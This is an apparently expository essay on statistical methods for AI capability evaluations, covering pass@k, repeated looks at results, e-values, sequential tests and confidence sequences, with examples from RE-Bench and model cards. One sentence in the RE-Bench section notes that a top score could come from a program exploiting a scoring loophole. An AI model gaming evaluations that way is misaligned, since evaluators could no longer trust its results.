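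Some score differences are far too large to be due to chance. Stein-Perlman (2025), in *AI companies’ eval reports mostly don’t support their claims*, describes cyber tests Meta ran with very poor elicitation. When other researchers repeated them with better elicitation, the score on one set of tests rose from 5% to 100%.

Claude Sonnet 3.6 scored 0.21 in Anthropic's evaluation on part of RE-Bench, a benchmark of machine learning research tasks, but had scored 0.51 in METR's. Stein-Perlman attributes the gap to METR's better elicitation, though Anthropic had warned that its scores were not directly comparable with METR's. Some of the gap may come from the number of attempts, because METR's method for RE-Bench takes the best of several runs, whereas Anthropic allowed one attempt.

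### Success within several attempts

Pass@k, which counts success in any of k attempts, is not an inflated estimate of the single-attempt rate. For a task on which each attempt succeeds with probability p, *Planning In Natural Language Improves LLM Search For Code Generation* (Planning In Natural Language, 2024) gives the formula

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k,

and averages the result over all the tasks in the test.

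The way successes are spread over the tasks matters a great deal. Each row below describes a test with a single-attempt rate of 40%:

| Chance of success on each task | pass@1 | pass@5 |
|---|---|---|
| 40% on every task | 40% | 92% |
| 75% on half the tasks, 5% on the rest | 40% | 61% |
| 100% on two tasks in five, 0% on the rest | 40% | 40% |

By contrast, the best of five whole-test scores, each on fresh questions, averages 48% in all three cases, and the extra eight points over 40% are due to luck. The increase from 40% to 61% in the middle row is real, because a user who attempts every task five times will complete 61% of them on average.

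To estimate pass@k, testers could make k attempts at each task and record whether any succeeded, but the result would be noisy. Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, instead make a larger number of attempts, n, count the successes, c, and calculate

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k).

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k of the n attempts, and C(n − c, k) is the number of ways to choose k failed attempts. The formula gives the share of groups of k attempts that contain at least one success. With three successes in ten attempts, 21 of the 252 groups of five contain only failures, so the estimate of pass@5 is 1 − 21/252, or about 92%.

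The estimate is unbiased (right on average) because any given group of k attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^k. If the true single-attempt rate p is 30%, the true pass@5 is 83%. With ten attempts, the estimate is 92% if three succeed, 78% if two do and 50% if one does, and it averages 83% over all possible outcomes.

Putting the observed success rate straight into 1 − (1 − p)^k underestimates pass@k on average. In the same example, this shortcut averages only 76%. Chen and colleagues explain that it amounts to drawing k attempts with replacement, so the same failure can count more than once. The difference shrinks with more recorded attempts. For 50 successes in 200 attempts, an example from *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), the estimator gives a pass@10 of 94.8% and the shortcut gives 94.4%.

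The estimator requires independent attempts, so it doesn't suit an agent that learns from its earlier failures. *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) also warns against treating the individual checks on one program as separate attempts, since passing one check of many doesn't make the program correct. Pass@k is itself a noisy score, so a developer who calculates pass@5 for twelve snapshots and reports the highest will overshoot the true pass@5, just as they would with single-attempt scores.

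### When someone can pick the best attempt

Pass@k is a realistic measure of danger if the person using the model can recognise a success. Someone attacking a computer system can see when an attempt has worked and ignore the failures. In the cyber tests that Google's *Gemini 2.5* (2025) describes, a challenge counts as solved if any attempt captures the flag, a hidden piece of data that proves the break-in. But someone with five versions of a laboratory protocol may have to spend time and materials trying each one to find out which works. If they can run only one trial, pass@1 is the better guide.

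Failed attempts must also have little downside. An attacker whose first few attempts alert the defenders may not get fifty more. For everyday programming, *HPC-Coder-V2* (2024) prefers pass@1 because users want code that is right the first time.

Another argument for counting several attempts doesn't depend on recognising success. Anthropic once planned to count a task as passed if the model succeeded at least once in ten tries. Its reasoning, quoted by Stein-Perlman, was that a model with a 10% success rate could probably be improved easily to a much higher one. A model with exactly that rate would still fail all ten tries 35% of the time.

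When users can't recognise a correct answer, they can still ask the model the same question many times and take the most common answer. The Future of Life Institute notes that OpenAI reported results on multiple-choice questions about biological risks this way, using 32 answers per question. Voting helps if the model gives the correct answer most often, but if it gives a particular wrong answer most often, more votes make the result worse.

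Comparisons between models need equal numbers of attempts. On one of Google's cyber benchmarks, Gemini 2.5 Pro got 30 to 50 attempts at each challenge, and the other models got 10 to 30. If a model solves a challenge on 3% of attempts, it has a 26% chance of solving it at least once in ten attempts and a 78% chance in fifty. Gemini 2.5 Pro solved six of the twelve hard challenges, but some of its lead may come from the extra attempts. Google's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025) has the opposite mismatch, listing single-attempt results for Deep Think on the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad beside best-of-32 results from the website MathArena.

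### How a score of about 0.15 became about 0.72

Allowing several attempts at each task raised a published RE-Bench score almost fivefold. Each task comes with a poor starting solution, which scores 0, and a good reference solution by the task's author, which scores 1. According to Stein-Perlman, Google DeepMind first reported a score of about 0.15 from single attempts at each task, then recalculated it with several attempts allowed and got about 0.72.

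The 9 May version of Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) supports part of this account. It lists an average score of 0.73 for the March version of the model and notes that Google had recalculated the RE-Bench results using METR's methodology. It doesn't list the earlier score or attribute the change to the number of attempts, so both details come from Stein-Perlman. The card's text still gives the model's average as roughly 10–30% of human expert performance.

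Google's later technical report makes his explanation plausible, because it describes METR's method. The model gets 32 hours for each task, split into either 43 runs of 45 minutes or 16 runs of two hours. Google made 64 of the shorter runs, repeatedly drew 43 of them at random, and took the highest score in each draw. For one task, in which the model can't see its own score and so couldn't pick its best run, Google used the average instead.

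This resampling method, called the bootstrap, normally draws with replacement. A draw of 43 runs from 64 then contains only about 31 different ones, so the result tends to be slightly too low, for the same reason as the shortcut for pass@k.

Most of the increase probably reflects real differences between runs. Each run produces a different program, and a user can keep the best one. If single runs averaged 0.15 with a standard deviation of 0.26 and followed a bell curve, the best of 43 would average about 0.72 even if the scoring were perfectly accurate. The highest score can also come from a scoring mistake or a program that exploits a loophole, so Google checked how the best-performing agent had achieved its score and found no obvious cheating.

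The recalculation didn't change Google's conclusion that the model was below its capability thresholds for AI research. In the technical report, the model's best runs scored between 50% and 125% of the best human-written solutions, which was still below the level at which Google raises an early warning. Google had set that level above human performance because it expected AI systems to match people sooner on short, self-contained tasks than on other work. An equally strict warning level for single attempts would have to be much lower.

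## Turning repeated looks into evidence with a guaranteed error rate

The highest of many noisy scores has no guaranteed error rate, but a developer can convert the same answers into a number that does. Statisticians call the method testing by betting. An imaginary gambler starts with a stake of 1 and bets against the null hypothesis, at odds that would be fair or unfavourable to her if it were true. If she makes a lot of money, either she was very lucky or the null hypothesis is false, so her wealth measures the evidence against it. *Test Martingales, Bayes Factors and p-Values* (Shafer, Shen and colleagues, 2009) traces the idea to the French mathematician Jean Ville, who introduced martingales into probability theory in 1939 and thought of them as betting strategies.

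### A bet on every answer

Suppose the null hypothesis is again that a model's true rate is at most 40%. The gambler multiplies her wealth by 1.5 each time the model answers correctly and by 2/3 each time it answers wrongly. If the true rate is exactly 40%, the average factor is 0.4 × 1.5 + 0.6 × 2/3 = 1, so the bet is fair. If the true rate is lower, she loses money on average; at 30%, the average factor is 0.92.

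One wrong answer exactly cancels one correct answer, so after any number of questions

evidence = 1.5^(correct − wrong).

The evidence depends only on the lead, which is the number of correct answers minus the number of wrong ones. A lead of 5 gives evidence of 7.6, and a lead of 10 gives 57.7. A score of 25 out of 50, which was enough for an alarm under the developer's original rule, is a lead of zero and gives evidence of 1.

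This is because each factor is the probability of that answer at a true rate of 60% divided by its probability at 40% (0.6/0.4 and 0.4/0.6), and a score of 25 out of 50 is equally probable at both rates. The earlier measure, with factors of 1.25 and 5/6, compared 50% with 40% and gave 2.8 for the same score. Both are legitimate bets against the same null hypothesis, but they suit different models. Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues (2022), in *Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference*, explain that the average logarithm of the gambler's wealth grows fastest if she bases her factors on the true probability.

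She doesn't know that probability, but she can put half her stake on each bet. Her wealth is then the average of what the two bets would have returned on the full stake, and the average factor by which her stake is multiplied is still no more than 1 under the null hypothesis.

| Score on 100 questions | Evidence, bet built for 50% | Evidence, bet built for 60% | Evidence, half the stake on each |
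|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0.13 | 0.0003 | 0.07 |
| 50 | 7.7 | 1 | 4.3 |
| 60 | 444 | 3,325 | 1,885 |

The split always ends up with at least half of what the better bet would have earned. But the gambler has to fix the shares before she sees any answers, because moving money to the winning bet afterwards would amount to picking the maximum again.

### E-values, e-processes and Ville's inequality

An e-value is a nonnegative measure of evidence whose expected value is at most 1 if the null hypothesis is true. The gambler's wealth after exactly 50 questions is an e-value. If the null is true, an e-value is 20 or higher at most 5% of the time, because a higher frequency would push its average above 1.

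That limit concerns a single look at a time chosen in advance. An e-process is a running measure of evidence that is an e-value at whatever time one stops, so

E[evidence when testing stops] ≤ 1

for every true rate of 40% or less and every stopping rule that uses only the results so far. The gambler's wealth qualifies. Stopping when she is ahead doesn't help her on average, because the runs in which she never gets ahead cost her as much as she gains in the others.

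Some null hypotheses are so broad that no single bet can be fair against every possibility they include and still make money when the hypothesis is false. Ramdas and colleagues describe one solution, which is to run a separate bet against each possibility and report the smallest wealth. The result is still an e-process, although it may not be a martingale.

Ville's inequality limits the peak of the evidence:

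P(evidence ever reaches c) ≤ 1/c, for any c above 1.

The proof is the same as for forecasts, except that the starting value is 1 instead of p0. If testing stops when the evidence first reaches c, or after N questions if that comes sooner, the average evidence at stopping is at most 1. Runs that reach c contribute at least c times their probability to this average, so the probability of reaching c is at most 1/c. This bound holds for every N, so it also holds over an unlimited number of questions.

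*Hypothesis testing with e-values* (2024) presents Ville's inequality as a version of the single-look limit that holds at all times at once. According to Ramdas and colleagues, Ville called it the theorem of gamblers' ruin because it limits the chance that a gambler who starts with 1 will win a casino's entire capital of c.

### An alarm at 20

A developer who wants a false alarm rate of at most 5% can therefore sound the alarm when the evidence first reaches 20. A lead of 7 gives 17.1 and a lead of 8 gives 25.6, so the alarm sounds at a lead of 8.

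The exact chance of a false alarm is easy to calculate here. Let r be the probability that a model with a true rate of 40% ever gets one correct answer ahead. It does so immediately with probability 0.4. Otherwise it is one behind and has to gain two, which has probability r². So

r = 0.4 + 0.6r²,

which has the solutions 1 and 2/3. The right one is 2/3, because Ville's inequality says that the evidence reaches 1.5 with probability at most 1/1.5. To get eight ahead, the model has to gain one answer eight times over, and the probability of that is (2/3)^8, or about 3.9%. The developer may look after every question and continue for as long as they like without raising it. If the true rate is 30%, the chance is only about 0.1%.

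If the true rate is 60%, the lead grows by an average of 0.2 per question, so the alarm goes off after 40 questions on average. At a true rate of 50%, the lead doesn't tend to rise or fall. The alarm will eventually go off, but the chance that it does so within 50 questions is only 26%. If a 50% success rate is the level of ability that worries the developer, a bet built for that rate would be better.

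The false alarm rate is 3.9% instead of 5% because the evidence skips over 20 and lands on 25.6. de la Peña, Klass and colleagues (2026), in *The Exact Ville Identity with Applications to E-Values*, turn this kind of slack into an exact account. For a fair bet, an alarm level c and a limit of N questions,

1 = c × P(alarm by question N) + overshoot + remainder.

The overshoot is the average amount by which the evidence exceeds c when the alarm goes off, counting runs without an alarm as zero. The remainder is the average evidence at question N in runs without an alarm, counting runs with an alarm as zero. If the odds are worse than fair, another term accounts for the gambler's average losses.

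For an alarm at 20, a limit of 50 questions and a true rate of 40%, the three terms are 0.59, 0.17 and 0.24. Dividing the first by 20 gives a false alarm rate of 3.0%. Because the evidence here is a ratio of two probabilities, the remainder, 0.24, is also the chance of missing a model whose true rate is 60%, the rate the bet was built for.

A developer who commits to stopping after 50 questions can lower the alarm threshold to a lead of 7 and stay within the error limit. The false alarm rate would be 4.7%, and the test would catch 80% of models with a true rate of 60%, up from 76%. The developer does have to stop at 50, because with unlimited questions the false alarm rate at that threshold is 5.9%. In an example from de la Peña and colleagues, which tests a rate of 50% against 60% over 150 observations, lowering the alarm level from 20 to about 13.2 raises the chance of detection from 64%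 to 71%.

The odds that a model is dangerous depend on both the evidence and how likely danger was to begin with, so evidence of 20 doesn't mean the odds are 20 to 1. Suppose the only possible true rates were 40% and 60%, and a forecaster gave the higher one a 5% chance. A lead of 8 would raise that chance to 57%.

### Reporting a peak after the evidence has fallen

Suppose a model gets 11 answers ahead and then does worse, so that its lead falls to 3. The evidence peaked at 1.5^11, or 86.5, and is now 3.4. If the developer set the alarm at 20 in advance, it has already gone off. The later fall doesn't undo the alarm's error guarantee, because the 5% limit applies to the peak.

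The peak also gives a valid p-value. By Ville's inequality, the running maximum reaches 1/u with probability at most u if the null hypothesis is true, which is the same as saying that

p = 1/(running maximum)

is u or less with probability at most u. Here the p-value is 1/86.5, or 0.012. Ramdas and colleagues call such a p-value anytime-valid, meaning that it keeps its error guarantee however often one looks and whenever one stops. It is never larger than 1 divided by the current evidence, so someone who only wants a p-value loses nothing by using the peak.

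The running maximum is not an e-value, however. At a true rate of 40%, the highest lead a model ever reaches is exactly k with probability (2/3)^k × 1/3, because it has to get k ahead and then never get one further. The average peak over unlimited questions is therefore

E[peak] = Σ 1.5^k × (2/3)^k × 1/3 = 1/3 + 1/3 + 1/3 + …,

which is infinite. Each extra step of the lead is a third less likely but makes the peak half as large again, so every possible peak adds the same amount to the average. After a limited number of questions the average is finite but well above 1. It is 1.2 after one question, about 5 after 50 and about 42 after 600. Choe and Ramdas (2024), in *Combining Evidence Across Filtrations*, show that the average peak grows without limit in many betting tests, including most of those in which the gambler doesn't reduce her bets too quickly.

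The distinction matters when someone combines the result with other evidence. If a separate test on new questions later gives an e-value of 3, the developer can multiply it by the present evidence of 3.4 and get about 10. Multiplying it by the peak of 86.5 gives about 260, which greatly exaggerates the evidence because the gambler no longer has that much money.

### Adjusters

An adjuster is a function that turns the running maximum of an e-process into a valid e-value. Dawid, de Rooij and colleagues (2010), in *Insuring against loss of evidence in game-theoretic probability*, and Shafer and colleagues both prove which functions work. An increasing function A is an adjuster if and only if

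∫ A(x)/x² dx (from 1 to ∞) ≤ 1.

The x² comes from Ville's inequality, by which an e-process's peak reaches level x with probability at most 1/x. In the worst case, the probability is exactly 1/x at every level, so the peak has density 1/x² and the integral is the average of A(peak). Any other e-process reaches high levels no more often, so its average is no larger.

One adjuster is A(x) = √x − 1. Dividing it by x² and integrating gives 2 − 1 = 1, the maximum allowed. It turns the peak of 86.5 into an e-value of about 8.3. In the developer's example, the average adjusted peak at a true rate of 40% is 0.82, which is below 1 because the evidence changes in jumps.

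Dawid and colleagues' proof shows where the 8.3 comes from. A second gambler divides her stake among many accounts, each with its own target. Each account copies the first gambler's bets until the first gambler's wealth reaches the target, then stops betting and keeps that amount per unit of stake. For √x − 1, the second gambler puts half of her stake into accounts with targets below 4, and nine tenths in total into accounts with targets below 100. When the first gambler's wealth peaks at 86.5, the accounts that have reached their targets hold 8.3 in total, which later wrong answers can't reduce. The remaining 11% of the stake keeps following the first gambler as her wealth falls to 3.4, and is then worth about 0.4, so the second gambler actually has about 8.7.

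Adjusters differ in how they treat small and large peaks:

| Peak of the evidence | √x − 1 | 0.1 × x^0.9 | (x − 1 − ln x)/(ln x)² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 3.5 | 1.5 | 1.8 |
| 86.5 | 8.3 | 5.5 | 4.1 |
| 10,000 | 99 | 398 | 118 |
| 1,000,000 | 999 | 25,119 | 5,239 |

Choe and Ramdas use the last adjuster by default because it overtakes the other two once the peak is large enough. But for the peaks a developer is likely to see on a few hundred questions, √x − 1 often keeps more of the peak. The developer has to choose the adjuster before seeing the results, because picking whichever gives the highest number would inflate the result again.

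*Probability-free pricing of adjusted American lookbacks* (2011) treats the adjustment as insurance against losing evidence, using results about the price of financial contracts that depend on the highest value so far. If the evidence never falls from 86.5, a developer who planned to report the adjusted peak has 8.3 instead of 86.5. If it falls to 3.4, the developer still has 8.3. Dawid and colleagues also suggest a compromise, in which the gambler keeps a fixed share of her stake in the original bet and insures the rest. With equal shares, the e-value would be 47 at the peak and 5.8 after the fall.

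Shafer and colleagues simulated a case in which insuring against lost evidence made a large difference. They generated 10,000 tosses of a coin that landed heads about 63% of the time, and tested the hypothesis that it was fair with a bet designed for a 75% heads rate. The evidence peaked at 7.3 × 10^15 but ended at only 2.2. Applying the second adjuster in the table to the peak gave 1.9 × 10^13, which is strong evidence for the correct conclusion that the coin was unfair. They chose 63% because, for this bet, it lies midway between the two hypotheses, which makes the evidence swing widely in both directions. The same happens to the bet that compares 60% with 40% when the true rate is 50%, so a developer could also find strong evidence and then lose it.

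*Carefree multiple testing with e-processes* (2025) also points out that the adjusted running maximum is itself an e-process and never falls, so nobody has a reason to regret collecting more data. But a developer who only needs an alarm shouldn't adjust first, because an adjusted value of 20 requires a peak of 441, while Ville's inequality allows an alarm at a peak of 20 with the same 5% limit on false alarms.

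### Bets placed after the answer

The guarantee requires the gambler to fix each bet before she sees the answer that settles it. *Two ways game-theoretic probability can improve data analysis* (2023) relates this rule to an old objection to statistical tests, that some improbable event always happens. A striking pattern counts as evidence only if someone named it beforehand, and a bet is by definition made in advance.

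The most likely way to break the rule in model testing is to discard failures. Suppose a tester reviews only the wrong answers and leaves each one out because she decides that the question was ambiguous or the software had crashed. The factor is then 1.5 for a correct answer and 1 for a wrong one, so at a true rate of 40% it averages 1.2. The evidence passes 20 after eight correct answers, which takes 20 questions on average, and a false alarm is certain if testing continues. She can still exclude faulty questions if she identifies them without knowing whether the model got them right.

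Choosing between bets afterwards is less obvious but has the same effect. If the gambler takes the better of the two bets in the first table after seeing each answer, her money is multiplied by 1.5 for a correct answer and by 5/6 for a wrong one. When the null hypothesis is true, the average factor is 1.1, which compounds to about 117 over 50 questions.

The gambler may, however, learn from earlier answers. Brannath and Fischer (2026), in *Anytime-valid testing with e-values and confirmatory adaptive designs*, state that the factor for each new batch of data may depend on all earlier data and on outside information, as long as its expected value given the earlier factors is at most 1. If she starts with the bet built for 60% and sees the model get about half of its answers right, she can therefore switch to the bet built for 50% from the next question on. The developer can also change the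 prompts or tools between questions, but the null hypothesis must then be that the true rate is at most 40% in every set-up used.

Ramdas and colleagues warn against betting the whole stake, which they call "betting the farm". A factor of 2.5 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one is fair at 40% accuracy, but the first wrong answer reduces the evidence to zero, and later correct answers can't raise it.

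### Answers that depend on one another

The calculation for each bet assumes that the next answer has at most a 40% chance of being correct, whatever the earlier answers were. An overall success rate of 40% doesn't guarantee this. Suppose the questions come in groups of five near-identical versions, and a model has a 40% chance of getting all five right and otherwise gets all five wrong. Its overall success rate is still 40%, but once it gets the first version right, it is certain to get the other four right, and the gambler keeps betting on them at odds meant for a 40% chance.

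One group then multiplies the evidence by 7.6 with probability 0.4 and by 0.13 with probability 0.6, for an average factor of 3.1. The alarm now goes off once the model has gotten just two more groups right than wrong, which happens with probability (2/3)², or 44%, instead of 3.9%. The evidence is calculated as before, but the null hypothesis of independent answers was false from the start, so the alarm doesn't show whether the true rate is above 40%. Placing one bet on each group, with a factor of 1.5 if the model gets it right and 2/3 if it doesn't, brings the false alarm rate back to 3.9%.

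Weaker dependence between answers raises the false alarm rate less. De la Peña and colleagues extend Ville's inequality to evidence that tends to rise, by adding the average increase to the starting value of 1. If earlier answers can raise the chance of a correct answer to at most 42%, each question multiplies the evidence by at most 1.017 on average. Over 50 questions this compounds to no more than 2.3, so the chance of a false alarm at a threshold of 20 is at most 2.3/20, or about 11%. Unlike Ville's limit, this one rises with the number of questions.

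Reusing questions creates the same problem when a developer tests several snapshots. In the earlier half-and-half mixture of easy questions (a 75% chance of success) and hard ones (5%), a question that one snapshot answered correctly is probably easy, so the next equally able snapshot has a 71% chance of getting it right too. The developer therefore can't multiply the two snapshots' e-values, but can average them. If two numbers each have an expected value of at most 1, so does their average, however strongly they depend on each other. Averaging e-values of 10 and 6 gives a combined e-value of 8, whereas multiplying them would wrongly give 60.

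### Stopping on information the bet ignores

An e-value can also go wrong if the tester bases her decision to stop on information that wasn't used in the bets. Suppose the questions are drawn at random from the same mixture of easy and hard ones, and she can see each question before the model answers it. If she stops as soon as the next question is hard, only easy questions count. The evidence when she stops averages 1.41 at a true rate of 40%, so it isn't an e-value.

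Choe and Ramdas found almost the same inflation in a simulation where the null hypothesis was true. They computed a measure of evidence from a summary of the data, but stopped when they saw five zeros in a row in the data themselves. The measure averaged 1.39 over 10,000 runs.

The alarm is more robust than the e-value. If the evidence reaches 20 before the tester stops, it would also have reached 20 in the full sequence, and the chance of that is still only 3.9%, even if the tester stops because a hard question is next. Choe and Ramdas prove more generally that the p-value based on the running maximum remains valid when the tester uses extra information to decide when to stop, and that an adjuster turns it into an e-value that also remains valid. This protects a tester who stops before the hard questions, but not one who skips them and carries on, because skipping changes which answers the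 model is tested on.

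## Looking again and again at one model while results arrive

A developer may also test a single fixed model, add questions in batches, and check the running total after each batch. These repeated checks cause extra false alarms. Many of the remedies come from medical statisticians, who have studied the problem for decades because doctors want to end a trial as soon as a treatment clearly helps or harms.

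### How the false alarms build up

An ordinary test turns the score into a z-score, the number of standard errors by which it differs from what the null hypothesis predicts. For a null rate of 40%, c correct answers out of n give

z = (c − 0.4n)/√(0.24n).

A two-sided test at the 5% level rejects the null hypothesis if z is above 1.96 or below −1.96. Armitage, McPherson and Rowe (1969), in *Repeated Significance Tests on Accumulating Data*, calculated how often this happens by chance when someone repeats the test on a growing dataset. For normally distributed data and equally spaced looks, the results are:

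| Looks | Chance of at least one false rejection |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 2 | 8% |
| 5 | 14% |
| 10 | 19% |
| 20 | 25% |
| 50 | 32% |

About half of these rejections are for high scores, so a developer who only wants an alarm for high scores gets a false one 2.5% of the time with one look, 7% with five and 10% with ten. The paper also covers right-or-wrong data. Weekend at Bernoulli's (2014), a blog post, reran that case with 10,000 simulations, and nearly all the results matched the published table to the first significant figure.

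If testing never stops, a false rejection is certain. Once a dataset has grown a hundredfold, the early answers make up only 1% of it, and the new z-score has a correlation of only 0.1 with the old one. The new test therefore has an almost independent 5% risk of false rejection, and this can happen any number of times. But each such test needs a hundred times as much data as the one before, so the figures in the table rise slowly.

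Hait (2026, *Target-Aware Sequential Inference*) measured the inflation in false positives by simulating a comparison of two equally good systems. Each run computed an ordinary 95% interval for the difference after every batch of results and stopped if the whole interval was above zero. This gave a false positive in 16.38% of 10,000 runs, compared with 2.5% for a single planned check.

### Wald's sequential probability ratio test

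In Abraham Wald's sequential probability ratio test, from the 1940s, the developer names two true rates, such as 40% and 60%, and tracks the same running evidence as in the previous section's bets. The test also has a lower line, at which testing ends without an alarm. If α is the acceptable chance of a false alarm and β the acceptable chance of a miss, the rule is approximately

alarm if the evidence reaches (1 − β)/α; stop without an alarm if it falls to β/(1 − α).

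For α = 5% and β = 20%, the lines are at 16 and 0.21. With the same factors of 1.5 and 2/3 as before, the alarm sounds when the model has a lead of seven, and testing ends without one when it is four behind. At a true rate of 40%, the chance of an alarm is

(1.5^4 − 1)/(1.5^11 − 1) ≈ 4.8%.

| True rate | Chance of an alarm | Average number of questions |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 4.8% | 17 |
| 50% | 36% | 28 |
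| 60% | 81% | 25 |

A single planned test with similar error rates needs 40 questions. If it raises an alarm at 22 or more correct answers, its false alarm rate is 3.9% and it catches 79% of models with a true rate of 60%. Wald and Jacob Wolfowitz proved in 1948 that no test with the same error rates as Wald's needs fewer questions on average when the model's true rate is either of the two named.

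The developer has to fix both rates and both lines in advance, but the number of questions has no upper limit. If the true rate is 50%, halfway between the named rates, about 22% of tests run past 40 questions and 2% run past 100. Long tests are a minor problem with multiple-choice questions, but could be a serious one if each task takes an expert a day to grade.

### A planned number of looks

Group-sequential tests have a maximum length and a planned number of looks, and they use a stricter threshold than 1.96 to make up for the extra looks. *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson’s 1974 article on sequential analysis* (Gluud and Thorlund, 2025) describes how McPherson explained the idea to doctors in a two-page note. Requiring a p-value of 1.07% or less at each of ten looks brings the overall error rate back to 5%. Dividing 5% by ten would give 0.5%, which is stricter than necessary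 because the looks share most of their data.

Pocock's boundary uses the same z-score at every look. O'Brien and Fleming's is very strict at first and relaxes as data accumulate. For five looks and a two-sided error rate of 5%, DeMets and Lan (1994), in *Interim Analysis*, give the lines

Pocock: z = 2.41 at every look;

O'Brien–Fleming: z = 2.04 × √(5/k) at look k.

If the developer plans 250 questions in five batches of 50 and tests a null rate of 40%, the alarm sounds at these totals:

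| Questions so far | Expected correct at 40% | Pocock | O'Brien–Fleming |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 20 | 29 | 36 |
| 100 | 40 | 52 | 56 |
| 150 | 60 | 75 | 76 |
| 200 | 80 | 97 | 96 |
| 250 | 100 | 119 | 116 |

The O'Brien–Fleming rule requires 16 more correct answers than expected at every look. A surplus of that size is much harder to reach by chance after 50 questions than after 250. A single planned test on 250 questions would also raise an alarm at 116 correct answers, so the four early looks barely affect the final threshold. Under Pocock's rule, a model that finishes with 117 correct answers may not trigger an alarm, even though the single test would have raised one.

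The single test has an almost 90% chance of catching a true rate of 50%. To keep that chance, the developer has to plan for about 300 questions with Pocock's boundary or about 257 with O'Brien and Fleming's. But when the true rate is 50%, testing usually ends early, after an average of about 170 questions with Pocock's boundary and 190 with O'Brien and Fleming's. Pocock's boundary is therefore better for catching a very capable model quickly, while O'Brien and Fleming's is better if the developer expects most models to be safe, since testing those will use all the planned questions.

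Both boundaries assume equally spaced looks, which are hard to arrange in practice. DeMets and Lan describe a trial of a heart drug with 3,837 patients and seven planned looks under the O'Brien–Fleming rule. At the sixth look, the z-score was 2.82, above the boundary of 2.23, and the monitoring board ended the trial almost a year early. But the board had met on calendar dates rather than after equal numbers of deaths, and critics asked what would have happened if it had decided to meet again a month later.

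Lan and DeMets developed error spending in response. The developer chooses a function that says how much of the 5% error rate the test may have used by the time a fraction t of the planned questions is complete. Two common choices imitate the older boundaries:

O'Brien–Fleming type: 2 − 2Φ(1.96/√t);

Pocock type: 0.05 × ln(1 + (e − 1)t).

By the halfway point, the O'Brien–Fleming type allows a 0.56% chance of a false alarm and the Pocock type allows 3.1%. If the developer first looks after 125 of 250 questions, the alarm line is at 66 correct answers with the O'Brien–Fleming type and 62 with the Pocock type. At each later look, a computer sets the line so that the chance of a first crossing at that look equals the additional false-alarm chance allowed since the previous look.

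Only the function and the planned total must be fixed in advance, so the developer can add a look when a result seems worrying. Choosing when to look based on the trend weakens the guarantee a little. According to DeMets and Lan, someone trying hard to abuse the method can double the error rate. With the usual functions, though, even deliberate timing did no more damage than could reasonably happen by accident.

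The function should also reflect how urgent an early alarm would be. A later trial of drugs for irregular heartbeats used a function that was less strict early on than O'Brien and Fleming's. The trial stopped after fewer than 10% of the expected events had occurred, because the drugs turned out to be harmful.

### Intervals that hold at every look

A confidence sequence is a series of intervals, one calculated after each answer, with at least a 95% chance that all of them contain the true rate. An ordinary 95% interval has that chance of containing the true rate only if you look once, at a sample size chosen in advance.

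One way to build a confidence sequence is to run a separate bet against every possible value of the true rate. After each answer, the interval contains the values against which the evidence is still below 20. By Ville's inequality, the true rate has at most a 5% chance of ever dropping out of the interval. The developer can sound an alarm when the whole interval is above 40%.

Hait gives a simple formula for differences between two systems' scores. Halved to fit right-or-wrong answers, it extends the interval on each side of the observed score by

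√((n + ρ) × ln((n + ρ)/(0.0025ρ))) / (2n),

where n is the number of questions and ρ is a number fixed in advance that determines where the sequence is most efficient. With ρ = 30, that is near 250 questions. For a model that gets about half of its answers right, the intervals are:

| Questions | Single planned interval | Confidence sequence |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | ±13.9 points | ±23.6 points |
| 250 | ±6.2 points | ±9.6 points |
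| 1,000 | ±3.1 points | ±5.0 points |
| 10,000 | ±1.0 points | ±1.7 points |

Even at its best, the confidence sequence is 1.55 times as wide as the single interval, so the developer needs about 2.4 times as many questions for the same precision. But they can check the results after every answer and never have to set a final number of questions.

This formula is cautious because it uses only the fact that scores have a limited range. In Hait's simulation with no real difference between the systems, it gave no false positives in 10,000 runs. Sequences that also use the observed variance are narrower. In another of his simulations, the better system led by 7.3 points and the questions fell into four groups, each with its own interval. Using the variance reduced the median number of paired questions needed to identify the better system from 7,980 to 4,520.

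Because all the intervals hold at once, the developer can keep the highest lower limit reached so far. If the interval after 300 questions starts at 42% and a later one starts at 39%, the developer can still use 42% as the lower limit. This is one running maximum that a developer can report without correction, as long as the model and the class of questions stay the same.

### One pooled interval or 57 separate ones

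Tests often mix subjects, so a developer has to decide whether a single interval for the overall score is enough. Hait measured the downside of requiring more than one interval, using PromptEval, a public collection of answers from 15 language models to the 14,042 questions of MMLU, an exam-style benchmark with 57 subjects. The models answered the questions under 100 prompt templates.

The simulated tests compared the two best models, Llama-3-70B-Instruct and Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct, which score 79.7% and 69.9% when every subject has equal weight. Each test drew questions from the stored answers, used the same question and prompt for both models, and checked after every 100 questions whether the interval for the difference excluded zero.

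Tests using one pooled interval needed a median of 305 questions. Tests that kept a separate valid interval for each subject and added them up needed a median of 30,385, even with the best way of dividing questions among subjects. With two other weightings of the subjects, the pooled median was again 305, and the best medians with separate intervals were 23,985 and 27,585.

Most of the difference comes from dividing the questions among subjects. If 57 subjects share the questions equally, each gets 1/57 of them and its interval is at least √57 times as wide. The method averages the widths of those intervals, which doesn't make them narrower, so it needs at least 57 times as many questions to reach the same width. Dividing the 5% error rate among 57 intervals makes each one wider still. Better allocation among subjects saved only 6% to 27% compared with an equal split.

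Hait describes the separate-interval method as intentionally conservative when only the overall score matters. He did not compare it with a sharper method by Spertus, Sridhar and Stark, which combines evidence across subjects without keeping an interval for each subject. He also picked the two models after seeing the full results, so the replay measures the resources needed to compare a known pair.

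Pooling requires the developer to fix the subject weights first, then either draw questions in those proportions or correct for any mismatch. Pooling suits a threshold on an overall biology score. If the policy treats each type of weapon separately, a pooled interval could hide a dangerous result in one of them.

A developer who can list a few weightings in advance can compromise and use fewer questions. When Hait checked after every ten questions, a median of 185 to 205 questions was enough to show that Llama led under one weighting. Showing that it led under all three took 285, and giving each weighting its own two-sided interval took 445. The figures for three weightings are somewhat optimistic because he tuned the sampling using the full data.

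### Choosing questions to finish sooner

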